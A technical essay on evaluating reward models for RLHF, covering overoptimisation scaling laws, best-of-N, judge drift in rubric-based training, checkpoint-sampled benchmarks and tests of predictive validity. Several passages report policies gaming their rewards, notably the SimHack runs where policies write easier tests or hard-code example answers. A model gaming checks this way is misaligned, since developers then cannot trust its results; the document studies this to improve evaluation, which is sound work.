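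They found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs are equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that loss through model size or training data. If that held generally, a test on the initial policy's responses would predict later behaviour well. But their reward models shared an architecture and a source of labels, and developers often compare reward models that differ in both. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak correlation between accuracy and policy performance.

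How far a policy can safely move also depends on the amount of preference data. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for this, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}.$$

Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, moving the policy further brings no more gain and risks overoptimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this limit by only $\log 2 \approx 0.7$. Doubling the limit requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 100,000 to 10 billion. The theory assumes that the quality of each response is independent of all others, which is unrealistic because reward models generalise from one response to another. Even so, the formula closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter ground truth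 model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula used for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods.

### How far best-of-N moves a policy

Best-of-N is a cheap way to see how a reward model behaves under optimisation, but it covers only the early part of these curves. The KL divergence between best-of-N responses and ordinary ones follows from $N$ alone. Rank all the policy's possible responses by score, and let $u$ be the share that score below a given response. If there are no ties, best-of-N makes that response $N u^{N-1}$ times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses. Since the average of $\log u$ for the best of $N$ is $-1/N$,

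$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N + (N-1)\left(-\frac{1}{N}\right) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For $N = 16$ this is $2.77 - 0.94 \approx 1.8$ nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The next table adds the ground truth reward for two invented reward models, calculated with Gao and colleagues' best-of-N formula. Model A has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, and model B has $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.08$.

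| $N$ | KL in nats | Ground truth reward with A | Ground truth reward with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 1,024 | 5.9 | 0.95 | 1.23 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 | 1.41 |

A developer who compared A and B with best-of-16 would choose A, although B is much better when the policy moves further from its starting point. The last row is also the largest distance Gao and colleagues tested with best-of-N.

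Training can go much further, and Ackermann and colleagues plot runs that reach a KL divergence of about 80 nats. Best-of-N would need around $10^{35}$ responses per prompt to match that, because each extra nat multiplies $N$ by about 2.7. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, since each step starts from where the last one ended, whereas best-of-N always samples from the initial policy.

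Best-of-N also cannot make any response more than $N$ times as likely as it was. If the initial policy gives a certain kind of response once in a million attempts, best-of-16 returns it at most once in 62,500, even if the reward model always scores it highest. Reinforcement learning can make that kind of response the policy's usual answer.

KL figures for reinforcement learning and best-of-N are not directly comparable as amounts of optimisation. Much of the KL in reinforcement learning comes from changes that affect neither the reward model's score nor the ground truth, so the ground truth peaks and declines at a larger KL than with best-of-N. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the ground truth against the reward model's score instead of KL. But changes that don't affect the reward can still matter for a benchmark with fixed responses, because they move the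 policy further from what the benchmark covers.

### Benchmark designs that track overoptimisation

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, asked which kinds of benchmark items best forecast how badly a reward model overoptimises. They drew 1,024 responses to each of 500 maths problems and ran best-of-N with 14 public reward models. For each reward model they fitted one curve $f$ to the ground truth reward and another, $g$, to the reward model's own score. The degree of overoptimisation is the area between the curves as a share of the area under $f$:

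$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}.$$

Here $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $k$ is the end of the measured range. A $\gamma$ of zero means the reward model's score follows the ground truth exactly. Measuring $\gamma$ takes over 500,000 responses per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a benchmark that would predict it from fewer responses.

They compared 16 designs by $r^2$, the square of the Pearson correlation between benchmark scores and $\gamma$. These are some of the results for one of their two policies, with the correctness of the final answer as the ground truth:

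| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | $r^2$ with $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| One, by a human | One, by GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.03 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, by GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.18 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, by a random model | 0.82 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three restyled versions of one GPT-4o solution | 0.21 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, by random models | 0.92 |
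| Three, by random models | Three, by random models | 0.94 |

The top row shows results for RewardBench's method of building maths items, where scores had almost no correlation with overoptimisation. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so length alone strongly indicated which was which. Adding responses from several models strengthened the correlation far more than restyling one response did. With the other policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the correlations were mostly lower but the pattern was similar.

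Kim and colleagues nevertheless warn against choosing a benchmark design only for its correlation with $\gamma$. Up to a point, designs that correlated better with $\gamma$ also predicted PPO results better, some with an $r^2$ above 0.83. But one design with an $r^2$ close to 0.9 for $\gamma$ reached only 0.74 for PPO. They suggest that strict accuracy, which requires every correct solution to score higher than every incorrect one, suits best-of-N, while PPO depends more on a stable training signal. They recommend treating $\gamma$ as "a useful tool, rather than the end goal".

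Another possible reason is that $\gamma$ describes overoptimisation only near the initial policy. Best-of-1,024 moves the policy just 5.9 nats, and PPO may move it much further. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that comparing average scores hides disagreements about the highest-scoring responses, which influence training most.

### Judge scores and independent quality during training

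In 2026, several groups tracked this drift in rubric-based training, where the reward model is a language model that judges whether a response meets each criterion on a list specific to the prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. To check whether the responses really improve, researchers have other judges grade the policy at intervals.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model on a separate medical benchmark. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

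The stronger judge is not the ground truth, and Yang and colleagues do not rely on the size of the gap between the two judges. If one judge scored responses higher than the other by a fixed amount, however, the gap would stay constant. A judge whose errors change as the policy changes could still produce some of the divergence.

To address this, they left out a random part of the criteria at each step. On the science questions, the best score during training was 67.5% with the full list and 69.8% with half the criteria left out. Between steps 400 and 600, the averages were 50.4% and 57.4%. A developer who compared the two rewards only at their peaks would therefore have seen about a third of the later difference.

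Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three more capable models on 83% of the medical criteria for the initial policy's responses, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%. During training, they took the criteria that each judge had newly marked as met since the previous check and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% for GPT-4o-mini and stayed between 15% and 21% for GPT-OSS-120B.

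The weak judge became less reliable as the policy changed, but the judges' ranking from before training held. On HealthBench, an outside medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended. Mahmoud and colleagues tested only this pair of judges, chosen from opposite ends of the quality range, so the result is weak evidence about judges closer in quality. The panel preferred the strong judge's trained policy when grading with the rubric, but judges without a rubric preferred the initial model.

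The timing of the split is hard to predict. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a known bias and recorded its score with and without the bonus from that bias. In six of eight combinations of bias and dataset, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it levelled off or fell. The split began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, and tended to begin earlier when the feature the judge favoured was already common in good responses. In the other two combinations, the scores never split, although the judge was just as biased.

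### Rewards that change with the policy

One way to handle drift is to change the reward during training. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has an AI agent review the policy's latest responses every five steps and revise the criteria, the scoring method or the way scores combine. A revision takes effect only if it does better than the current version on recent responses.

Experiments starting from Qwen3-4B compared EvoRS with training on fixed rubrics for writing and role-play. With fixed rubrics, the scores of responses later in training fell in a narrow range, which left less reward variance for the policy to learn from. A separate audit found known patterns of gaming the reward in 7.7% of writing responses before training, about 14% after training with fixed rubrics and 6.5% after training with EvoRS. Overall quality on role-play was 60.9 before training, about 60 with fixed rubrics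 and 65.7 with EvoRS.

Li and colleagues then started a new run using the final reward from the EvoRS role-play run, and kept it fixed throughout. The policy scored 60.6, no better than the untrained model. This is a single ablation, but it suggests that the best reward for the end of training may be a poor one for the beginning. If so, a benchmark built only from late responses could mislead developers as much as one built only from early responses. This is a reason to sample from checkpoints throughout training.

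Benchmarking is also harder when the reward model changes during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes a reward model that adapts to the policy's internal states. A benchmark score from before training describes only the initial version of such a model.

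## Sampling responses from training checkpoints

Checkpoints are copies of the policy saved at intervals during training. If a benchmark takes its responses from several of them, a developer can see how a reward model's accuracy changes as the policy trains.

No widely used reward model benchmark seems to sample responses from training checkpoints. For example, the part of PPE with checkable answers uses responses from four finished models, two with open weights and two commercial, according to LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*. But several groups have saved and scored responses from training runs for other purposes, and their experiments provide much of what a benchmark builder would need to know.

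### The procedure

The basic method has six steps:

1. Choose prompts like those that policies will see in training.
2. Train one or more policies and save checkpoints at regular intervals, including one before training starts.
3. Sample several responses to each prompt from each checkpoint.
4. Label the responses by a method that is independent of the reward models under test, such as an answer key, human annotators or a panel of stronger models.
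5. Form items from these responses, some within a single checkpoint and some across checkpoints.
6. Run each reward model on the items and report its accuracy separately for each training step.

The choice of prompts can greatly affect how well a benchmark predicts policy performance. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models' accuracy on 500 of the prompts used in policy training with their accuracy on RewardBench 2, using labels from the same ground truth reward model for both. Accuracy on the training prompts predicted much better which reward model would improve the policy most, while accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with policy improvement. The responses in the two sets also came from different sources, so the prompts may not fully explain the difference.

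Saving the responses is enough for most purposes and takes far less storage than saving the policy's parameters. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) saved responses to a fixed set of prompts every 10 steps, or about 47 sets per run. Labelling the responses costs more than storing them. With 500 prompts and eight responses to each, 47 checkpoints would produce 188,000 responses. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) put the cost of grading 1,000 medical responses at $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with the small open model Gemma 4 26B. At those prices, labelling all 188,000 responses would cost about $25,000 with Claude or $85 with Gemma.

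A developer on a budget could label only some of the checkpoints, ideally those around the point where quality stops improving. Mahmoud and colleagues located that point without a judge by sampling answers with the rubric in the policy's instructions, then measuring how much less likely the same policy was to produce those answers without the rubric. In each of their four runs, this drop in probability was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the reference panel's score.

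Responses generated during training can also be used to test rewards. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) logged whether each of the 25,600 answers in a 100-step run was correct. The paper's proposed reward stayed below the policy's true accuracy throughout, by 0.04 to 0.06 on average, so there was no sign of overoptimisation. But a log like this tests a reward only on responses that it helped to produce. To compare reward models, a developer has to run all of them on the same responses.

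Items that compare responses from the same checkpoint are closest to what a reward model does in training. GRPO compares several responses that the policy wrote to the same prompt at the same step, so errors in those comparisons directly affect what the policy learns. Policy gradient training never compares an early response with a late one, but items that compare responses from different checkpoints are still useful. They test whether a reward model's score rises only when quality does, since the early response may be better once overoptimisation begins.

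These items need to be balanced so that the earlier response is better in half of the pairs. If responses get longer during training and the later response is better in 80% of the pairs, a reward model that just gives longer responses higher rewards would be 80% accurate. With balanced pairs, its accuracy would be 50%.

### Accuracy by training step

Here are invented results for two reward models at four successive checkpoints:

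| Checkpoint | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 75% |
| 2 | 74% | 74% |
| 3 | 65% | 72% |
| 4 | 58% | 70% |
| Average | 69.25% | 72.75% |

A leads by 5 points at the first checkpoint, but B leads by 3.5 points on average across all checkpoints. The better choice depends on how long the developer plans to train. B looks safer for a run as long as this one, but A is ahead over the first two checkpoints, averaging 77% against B's 74.5%. A is also the natural choice for best-of-N with the initial policy.

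A plain average weights all four checkpoints equally, but nobody has established that they are equally important. Errors at late checkpoints affect the final policy most directly, while errors at early checkpoints can send training in a direction that later steps do not correct. It's better to publish the whole table than a single number.

Both reward models get less accurate in this example, but the decline alone is not evidence that the policy is exploiting them, because the items may also have become harder. Comparing A with B at the same checkpoint avoids this problem, since both are tested on the same items.

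Splitting a benchmark by training step also makes each score noisier. If 2,000 items are split evenly across ten checkpoints, each checkpoint has 200, and an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The average over all ten is more precise, but less so than if the 2,000 items were independent, because the same prompts appear at every checkpoint.

### Evidence that a fixed set can miss the change

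Raychev and colleagues trained two kinds of language-model judges for creative writing. Thinking judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and Answer-Only judges gave the verdict alone. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes served as the ground truth. On pairs of human-written stories, Thinking judges agreed with the ground-truth judge more often than Answer-Only judges did at every model size. The researchers then trained policies with online DPO, which keeps sampling new pairs from the current policy. The Answer-Only judge produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons.

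The timing of evaluation matters because a policy's performance can fall later in training. Training raised the accuracy of one of their judges, a 4-billion-parameter Thinking model, from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy trained with the improved judge peaked at an Elo rating of 803 (a score based on wins and losses in paired comparisons), but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the policy trained with the original judge.

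A benchmark with responses from checkpoints might have shown that the improved judge became less accurate. Raychev and colleagues cannot confirm this, because they measured the policies' quality but not how often the judges ranked the policies' own responses correctly. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, and a smaller follow-up with a different ground truth judge was inconclusive.

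Plesner and colleagues also tested judges on a fixed set of responses, and warn that the results do not describe the judges' errors as the policy changes. The same problem arises in robotics. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of programs and models that check robots' behaviour, points out that a checker can match human judgments on ordinary attempts but fail on the attempts that training encourages.

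### A fixed set collected during GRPO training

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, come closest to the procedure above. They studied judges that use rubrics to evaluate answers to open-ended medical and scientific questions. They used GRPO to train two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, with rewards from either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the more capable GPT-OSS-20B. During training, they collected the policies' responses into a fixed set.

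Three larger models, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, then voted on whether each response met each criterion, and the majority verdict became the gold label. A judge's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match these labels. This differs from ranking accuracy because the judge assesses one response at a time.

The experiment compared different ways of asking the same model for a judgement. In one version the judge marked each criterion true or false, and in another it gave a rating from 0 to 10. Ratings produced better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons but were not consistently more accurate. The results for the two judges pointed in opposite directions:

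| Judge | Ratings more accurate | Ratings trained the better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3 of 4 settings | 3 of 8 comparisons |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 of 4 settings | 7 of 8 comparisons |

A developer who relied on accuracy would have chosen ratings for the Qwen judge, where they mostly did not help, and rejected them for GPT-OSS-20B, where they nearly always helped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ratings help because they produce fewer ties. If every response to a prompt gets the same reward, that prompt provides no learning signal for GRPO.

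Ten out of 16 is weak evidence by itself, since chance alone would produce a result at least that high about 23% of the time. The comparisons are also not independent, because the researchers tested each policy on two sets of questions. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The seven out of eight for GPT-OSS-20B is more convincing. GPT-OSS-120B helped set the gold labels and also graded the finished policies. This overlap should have made accuracy and policy scores agree more, so their disagreement is more striking.

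Accuracy was more useful for choosing whether the judge should assess all the criteria in one call or separately. With a single call, the judge's accuracy fell in seven of eight settings, and the resulting policy was worse in 10 of 16 comparisons.

The main results give one accuracy per setting rather than one per training step, so they don't show whether accuracy on responses sampled during training predicts policy performance better than accuracy on responses from the initial policy. The source of the responses may also matter less than how much they differ in quality.

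### Recorded runs as a source of responses

A benchmark builder may be able to reuse responses from existing training runs instead of training new policies. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) wanted to predict when a policy begins to exploit a loophole, so they recorded the responses and rewards at every step of 325 reinforcement learning runs. They plan to release the data. The runs used 0.6-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, produced over 19.3 million responses and took about 9,000 GPU-hours, or 28 per run.

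Each response is a program for a coding problem, labeled as correct, a hack or neither. In one set of runs, the policy could earn full reward by writing its own, easier test, and in the other it could hard-code the answers to examples in the prompt. A developer could turn these data into a benchmark by pairing a correct program with a hack for the same problem from the same training step, then checking whether each reward model scores the correct program higher.

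Such a benchmark could show whether a reward model recognises hard-coded answers, but not which of that model's weaknesses a policy would find. The rewards came from automatic tests with a deliberate loophole, not from a reward model, so the policies learned to exploit those tests.

The same runs show that the step number is an unreliable measure of how far training has gone. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the responses are hacks. They used the median onset in five runs to predict the median in five more with identical settings, and the prediction was off by 23.5% on average. The onset also changed with the learning rate, the order of the prompts and the number of responses per prompt. Step 200 can come before the onset in one run and well after it in another. A benchmark builder should therefore sample from several runs and record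 each checkpoint's KL divergence as well as its step.

### Errors that natural responses rarely contain

Some errors are so rare that even a large sample contains few of them. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason for constructing responses on purpose in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*. Their benchmark, CSEG-Bench, is for reward models that assess search agents, which are language models that look up documents and cite them. The reward model checks step by step how an answer uses its sources and stops at the first failure. It labels the answer from 1, if there is no relevant citation, to 7, if the answer passes every check.

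Sampling responses from Qwen3-8B produced 2,636 examples of the first decision, but only 72 of the decision about whether an answer identifies which sources disagree. The constructed data had about 976 examples of each decision. Getting that many examples of the rarer decision by sampling would have taken nearly 14 times as many responses, which would also have produced about 36,000 examples of the first decision.

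Each example combines a real question, the documents that a search had found, any further documents that were necessary, and an answer rewritten to contain the intended error. One language model confirmed 1,718 of the 1,856 examples. Two others then tried to reproduce every decision, and human experts removed 558 examples that they disagreed with or that were too easy, leaving 1,160.

Zhao and colleagues also trained reward models on both kinds of data. Those trained on constructed examples were 12.6 points more accurate at 4 billion parameters and 20.2 points more accurate at 8 billion. But the models were tested on CSEG-Bench, whose examples came from the same construction process, so the comparison favours the constructed data.

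Training also changes which errors are rare. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B for 200 steps with one of their reward models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the policy's answers to 512 questions before and after:

| Label | First failure | Step 0 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No relevant citation | 186 | 20 |
| 2 | Only one source | 42 | 4 |
| 3 | Sources trace back to the same origin | 123 | 172 |
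| 4 | Overlooks a conflict between sources | 63 | 110 |
| 5 | Overstates or understates agreement, or does not say which sources disagree | 53 | 123 |
| 6 | Weighs conflicting sources badly | 20 | 33 |
| 7 | None | 25 | 50 |

At step 0, 36% of the answers had no relevant citation, compared with 4% at step 200. The share with label 4 or 5 doubled, from 23% to 46%. A benchmark with natural responses from step 0 would devote over a third of its items to an error that training almost eliminates. Later checkpoints would supply more of the subtler errors, and a builder could construct whatever was still missing. (Frick and colleagues' objection to planted errors still applies to the constructed part.)

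The downstream test of CSEG-Bench used only two reward models. With the more accurate one, the share of answers labelled 5 to 7 rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. With the less accurate one, it ended about 10 points lower. Zhao and colleagues take this as support for the benchmark's predictive validity, but a benchmark with no predictive value would rank two reward models correctly half the time.

### Dependence on the reward model used in training

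Training pushes a policy towards responses that its reward model overrates, so responses sampled from its checkpoints often exploit that reward model's weaknesses but rarely exploit weaknesses specific to other reward models.

Suppose that reward models A, B and C are equally good but have different flaws. Each ranks 80% of items correctly when its own flaw plays no part and 30% when it does. At the start of training, each flaw affects 5% of items. By the end of a run with A, A's flaw affects 40% of items and the other two still affect 5%. A's accuracy on the late responses is then

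$$0.6 \times 80\% + 0.4 \times 30\% = 60\%,$$

while B and C get 77.5%. The next table adds a run with B:

| Source of late responses | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with A | 60% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Policy trained with B | 77.5% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Average | 68.75% | 68.75% | 77.5% |

The second run makes A and B equal again, but C now looks better than both, only because nobody has trained a policy with it. New reward models would always have this advantage over those used to build the benchmark. One remedy is to score each reward model only on responses from runs that used other reward models. All three then score 77.5%.

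This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the responses that matter most for each reward model, those that exploit its own flaw. The runs with A and B give some idea of the missing effect, since each reward model is 17.5 points less accurate on its own run than on the other's. C's drop in accuracy could be smaller or much larger.

A builder with training runs under several reward models can test whether the benchmark's predictions hold for a reward model it wasn't built from. They leave out all the responses from one reward model's run, build the benchmark from the rest, and check whether it predicts how well the policy from the omitted run performed, repeating this for each reward model. If the predictions fail for the omitted reward models, there is little reason to trust them for a new one.

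In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) built a test set that depends on one verifier, although its responses don't come from checkpoints. They collected 168 answers on which the rule-based checker math-verify disagreed with the language model o3, and people labelled which was right. They then used three verifiers to train copies of the same policy. Before training, the policy averaged 13.31 on a group of maths and science tests.

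| Verifier | Agreement with human labels | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 5.95% | 16.30 |
| general-verifier | 82.74% | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.24% | 31.80 |

The test set correctly ranked GPT-OSS-120B first. But general-verifier, a small model trained to check answers, made the policy worse, while math-verify improved it slightly. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their selection works against math-verify. The 5.95% covers only cases where math-verify disagreed with o3, so it doesn't show how often math-verify is wrong overall.

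The dependence may be weaker between similar judges. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which a training judge wrongly marked a criterion as met. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but both made each type of error in nearly the same proportion. In 36.0% of cases the answer met only part of the criterion, in 34.6% the judge gave credit for something the answer didn't state, and in the rest the judge accepted a loose match. Responses from a run with one judge could therefore be a reasonable test for another. However, both judges were language models applying the same rubrics, and two judges can make the same type of error on different responses. A reward model that gives a single score without a rubric may have other weaknesses.

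### Problems with late checkpoints

As a policy settles on one way of answering, its responses to a prompt become more alike and harder to form items from. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, 57% of the groups of eight answers were all correct or all incorrect, so none of those groups can supply an item that compares a correct answer with an incorrect one.

If the policy answers a question correctly half the time, eight samples will include both correct and incorrect answers in 99% of cases. If it is correct 95% of the time, eight samples will include both in only 34% of cases, and 32 samples will in 81%. A builder should therefore draw more samples per question from late checkpoints. More random sampling would also add variety, but the responses would no longer be typical of what the policy writes in training.

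The prompts that still yield items late in training are also not a random selection. The policy may have learned to solve the easy ones, leaving mostly hard ones. A reward model's accuracy could then fall because the mix of prompts has changed. To check for this, a benchmark builder can also report accuracy on only the prompts that yield items at every checkpoint.

Labels can also become less reliable as the differences between responses get subtler. For example, if a reward model's true accuracy stays at 80% while the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 20%, and the errors are random, its measured accuracy falls from 77% to 68%. Raychev and colleagues found that their ground truth judge agreed with 79% of the Reddit preferences on human-written stories, but they warn that this doesn't establish its reliability on what the policies generated later.

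A builder can estimate the label error at each stage of training by having people check a sample of labels from every checkpoint. Answer keys are less likely to drift, but they cover only some tasks. For tasks with many steps, such as operating a computer, *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combined automatic checks of whether the whole task succeeded with a stronger model's judgments of individual steps, decided by majority vote. If the stronger model's judgments became less reliable late in training, the automatic checks would be unaffected.

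Like any benchmark, a checkpoint benchmark can leak into training data. It also becomes outdated because it contains only the exploits that earlier policies found in earlier reward models. Builders can publish the prompts, training settings and labelling method so that others can add new runs. Runs like Deng and colleagues' take about 28 GPU-hours each, which is little enough compute to repeat them regularly, at least with small policies. Keeping a few old runs in each new version would let developers compare scores between versions.

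## Testing the forecast against trained policies

A benchmark has predictive validity if its scores forecast downstream performance. Researchers test this by correlating reward models' benchmark scores with their downstream performance. The test is fair only if every reward model gets the same starting policy, prompts and settings.

A developer who needs only one reward model may care more about selection regret, the performance lost by choosing the top scorer on the benchmark instead of the candidate that trains the best policy. If the top scorer trains a policy rated 70 and the best candidate would have trained one rated 74, the regret is 4 points. Regret can be large even if benchmark scores correlate strongly with policy performance, or zero even if the correlation is weak.

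Many benchmark builders don't test their claims. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, meaning that a benchmark measures what it is intended to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Nine reward models and a public vote

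The PPE experiment is the only one of the main validation studies in which people judged the trained policies. Frick and colleagues turned each of the nine reward models' scores into preference pairs. For each prompt, the chosen response was the one the reward model scored highest, and the rejected response was the one at a randomly drawn rank, which was the same for all nine models. They then used DPO to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of pairs, making the chosen responses more probable relative to the rejected ones. The nine training runs therefore differed only in how the reward model had ranked the same 128,000 responses.

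The table compares the policies' Arena scores, based on 12,190 votes, with three of the reward models' results on PPE. The last column is the Spearman correlation between each reward model's ranking of 20 language models and the voters' ranking.

| Reward model | Policy's Arena score | Accuracy on votes | Accuracy on verified pairs | Agreement on ranking of 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 66.6% | 69% | 0.93 |
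| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 64.6% | 62% | 0.91 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 62.1% | 60% | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 59.1% | 64% | 0.69 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 60.6% | 61% | 0.89 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 62.4% | 61% | 0.88 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 56.6% | 56% | 0.95 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 61.0% | 63% | 0.76 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 59.3% | 61% | 0.86 |
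| **Pearson correlation with Arena score** | | 0.71 | 0.60 | −0.05 |

Accuracy on the votes was the best predictor. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for PPE, which rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weakest prompt categories instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one domain, even if the model does well on average.

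On the questions with checkable answers, maths was the most predictive single test. The most predictive metric was the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly drawn correct response scores above a randomly drawn incorrect one. Best-of-N results on the same questions were less predictive. Frick and colleagues think this may be because DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, which gives the policy fewer chances to exploit a reward model's errors.

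Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena scores. This is weaker evidence against RewardBench than it seems, because Frick and colleagues had picked popular reward models that already did well on it. When all the models score high on a test, the remaining differences between them are small and noisy. PPE did not have this problem, because nobody had used it to pick the models.

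PPE also had an advantage, because Chatbot Arena users supplied both the votes in the benchmark and the votes on the trained policies. Most of the training prompts also came from the same collection of Arena conversations. If voters like a certain style, a reward model that scores that style highly will do well on the benchmark and train a policy they like. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlations with accuracy on votes fell slightly, while those with accuracy on verified pairs did not change. For a developer who isn't aiming to please Arena voters, the unadjusted correlation is probably a little too high.

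### How uncertain a correlation from nine reward models is

A correlation calculated from a few reward models can be far from the one that a larger sample would give. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty is Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation $r$ into a number with a roughly normal distribution:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}.$$

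Here $n$ is the number of reward models. For a correlation of 0.70 and nine reward models, $z$ is 0.87 and its standard error is 0.41. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, then converting back, gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.93, so the benchmark could have almost no predictive value or could predict policy performance very well. At the same correlation, researchers would need about 41 reward models to raise the lower end to 0.5.

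The thousands of items in a benchmark make each reward model's score more precise, but the graph still has only nine points. The formula also assumes that the reward models are independent, but the two Athene models came from one project. Four of that project's researchers also worked on PPE. Without the Athene models, the correlation between accuracy on votes and Arena score drops from 0.71 to 0.28.

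Selection regret also depends heavily on two of the nine candidates. Among all nine, the reward model with the highest accuracy on votes trained the best policy, so the regret was zero. Without those two, a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, whose policy scored 1176, while the best policy, trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward, scored 1204. The regret would have been 28 points, and only 32 points separate the best and worst of the remaining seven policies.

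The highest correlations may also be inflated because Frick and colleagues compared at least 74 combinations of metric and prompt category against the same nine Arena scores. A metric with no predictive value has about a 0.8% chance of reaching a correlation of 0.77 or more across nine reward models. If all 74 combinations had no predictive value and were independent, the chance that at least one would reach 0.77 would be about 43%. The real metrics overlap heavily, so the true chance is lower, but the best of many metrics will usually do worse on a new set of reward models.

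### Ranking responses and ranking systems

In the PPE table, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B reproduced the voters' ranking of 20 language models almost perfectly, better than the other eight reward models. Yet it had the lowest accuracy on individual votes, and its policy did slightly worse than the untrained Llama. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B was the worst of the nine at ranking language models, but its policy came fourth.

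Ranking whole systems is easier in one respect, because random errors cancel out. Suppose that system A writes the better response to 70% of prompts and system B to the other 30%. A reward model judges each pair correctly only 60% of the time, with errors at random. It will prefer A on

$$0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 54\%$$

of prompts. Over 1,000 prompts, it has a better than 99% chance of ranking A above B overall, even though it gets 400 of the individual comparisons wrong.

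A reward model could also rank 20 systems correctly without judging the quality of their responses, if it had learned to recognise the style of the strongest language models. This ability would not help in training, where all the responses to a prompt come from one policy and the reward model has to tell which of them is better.

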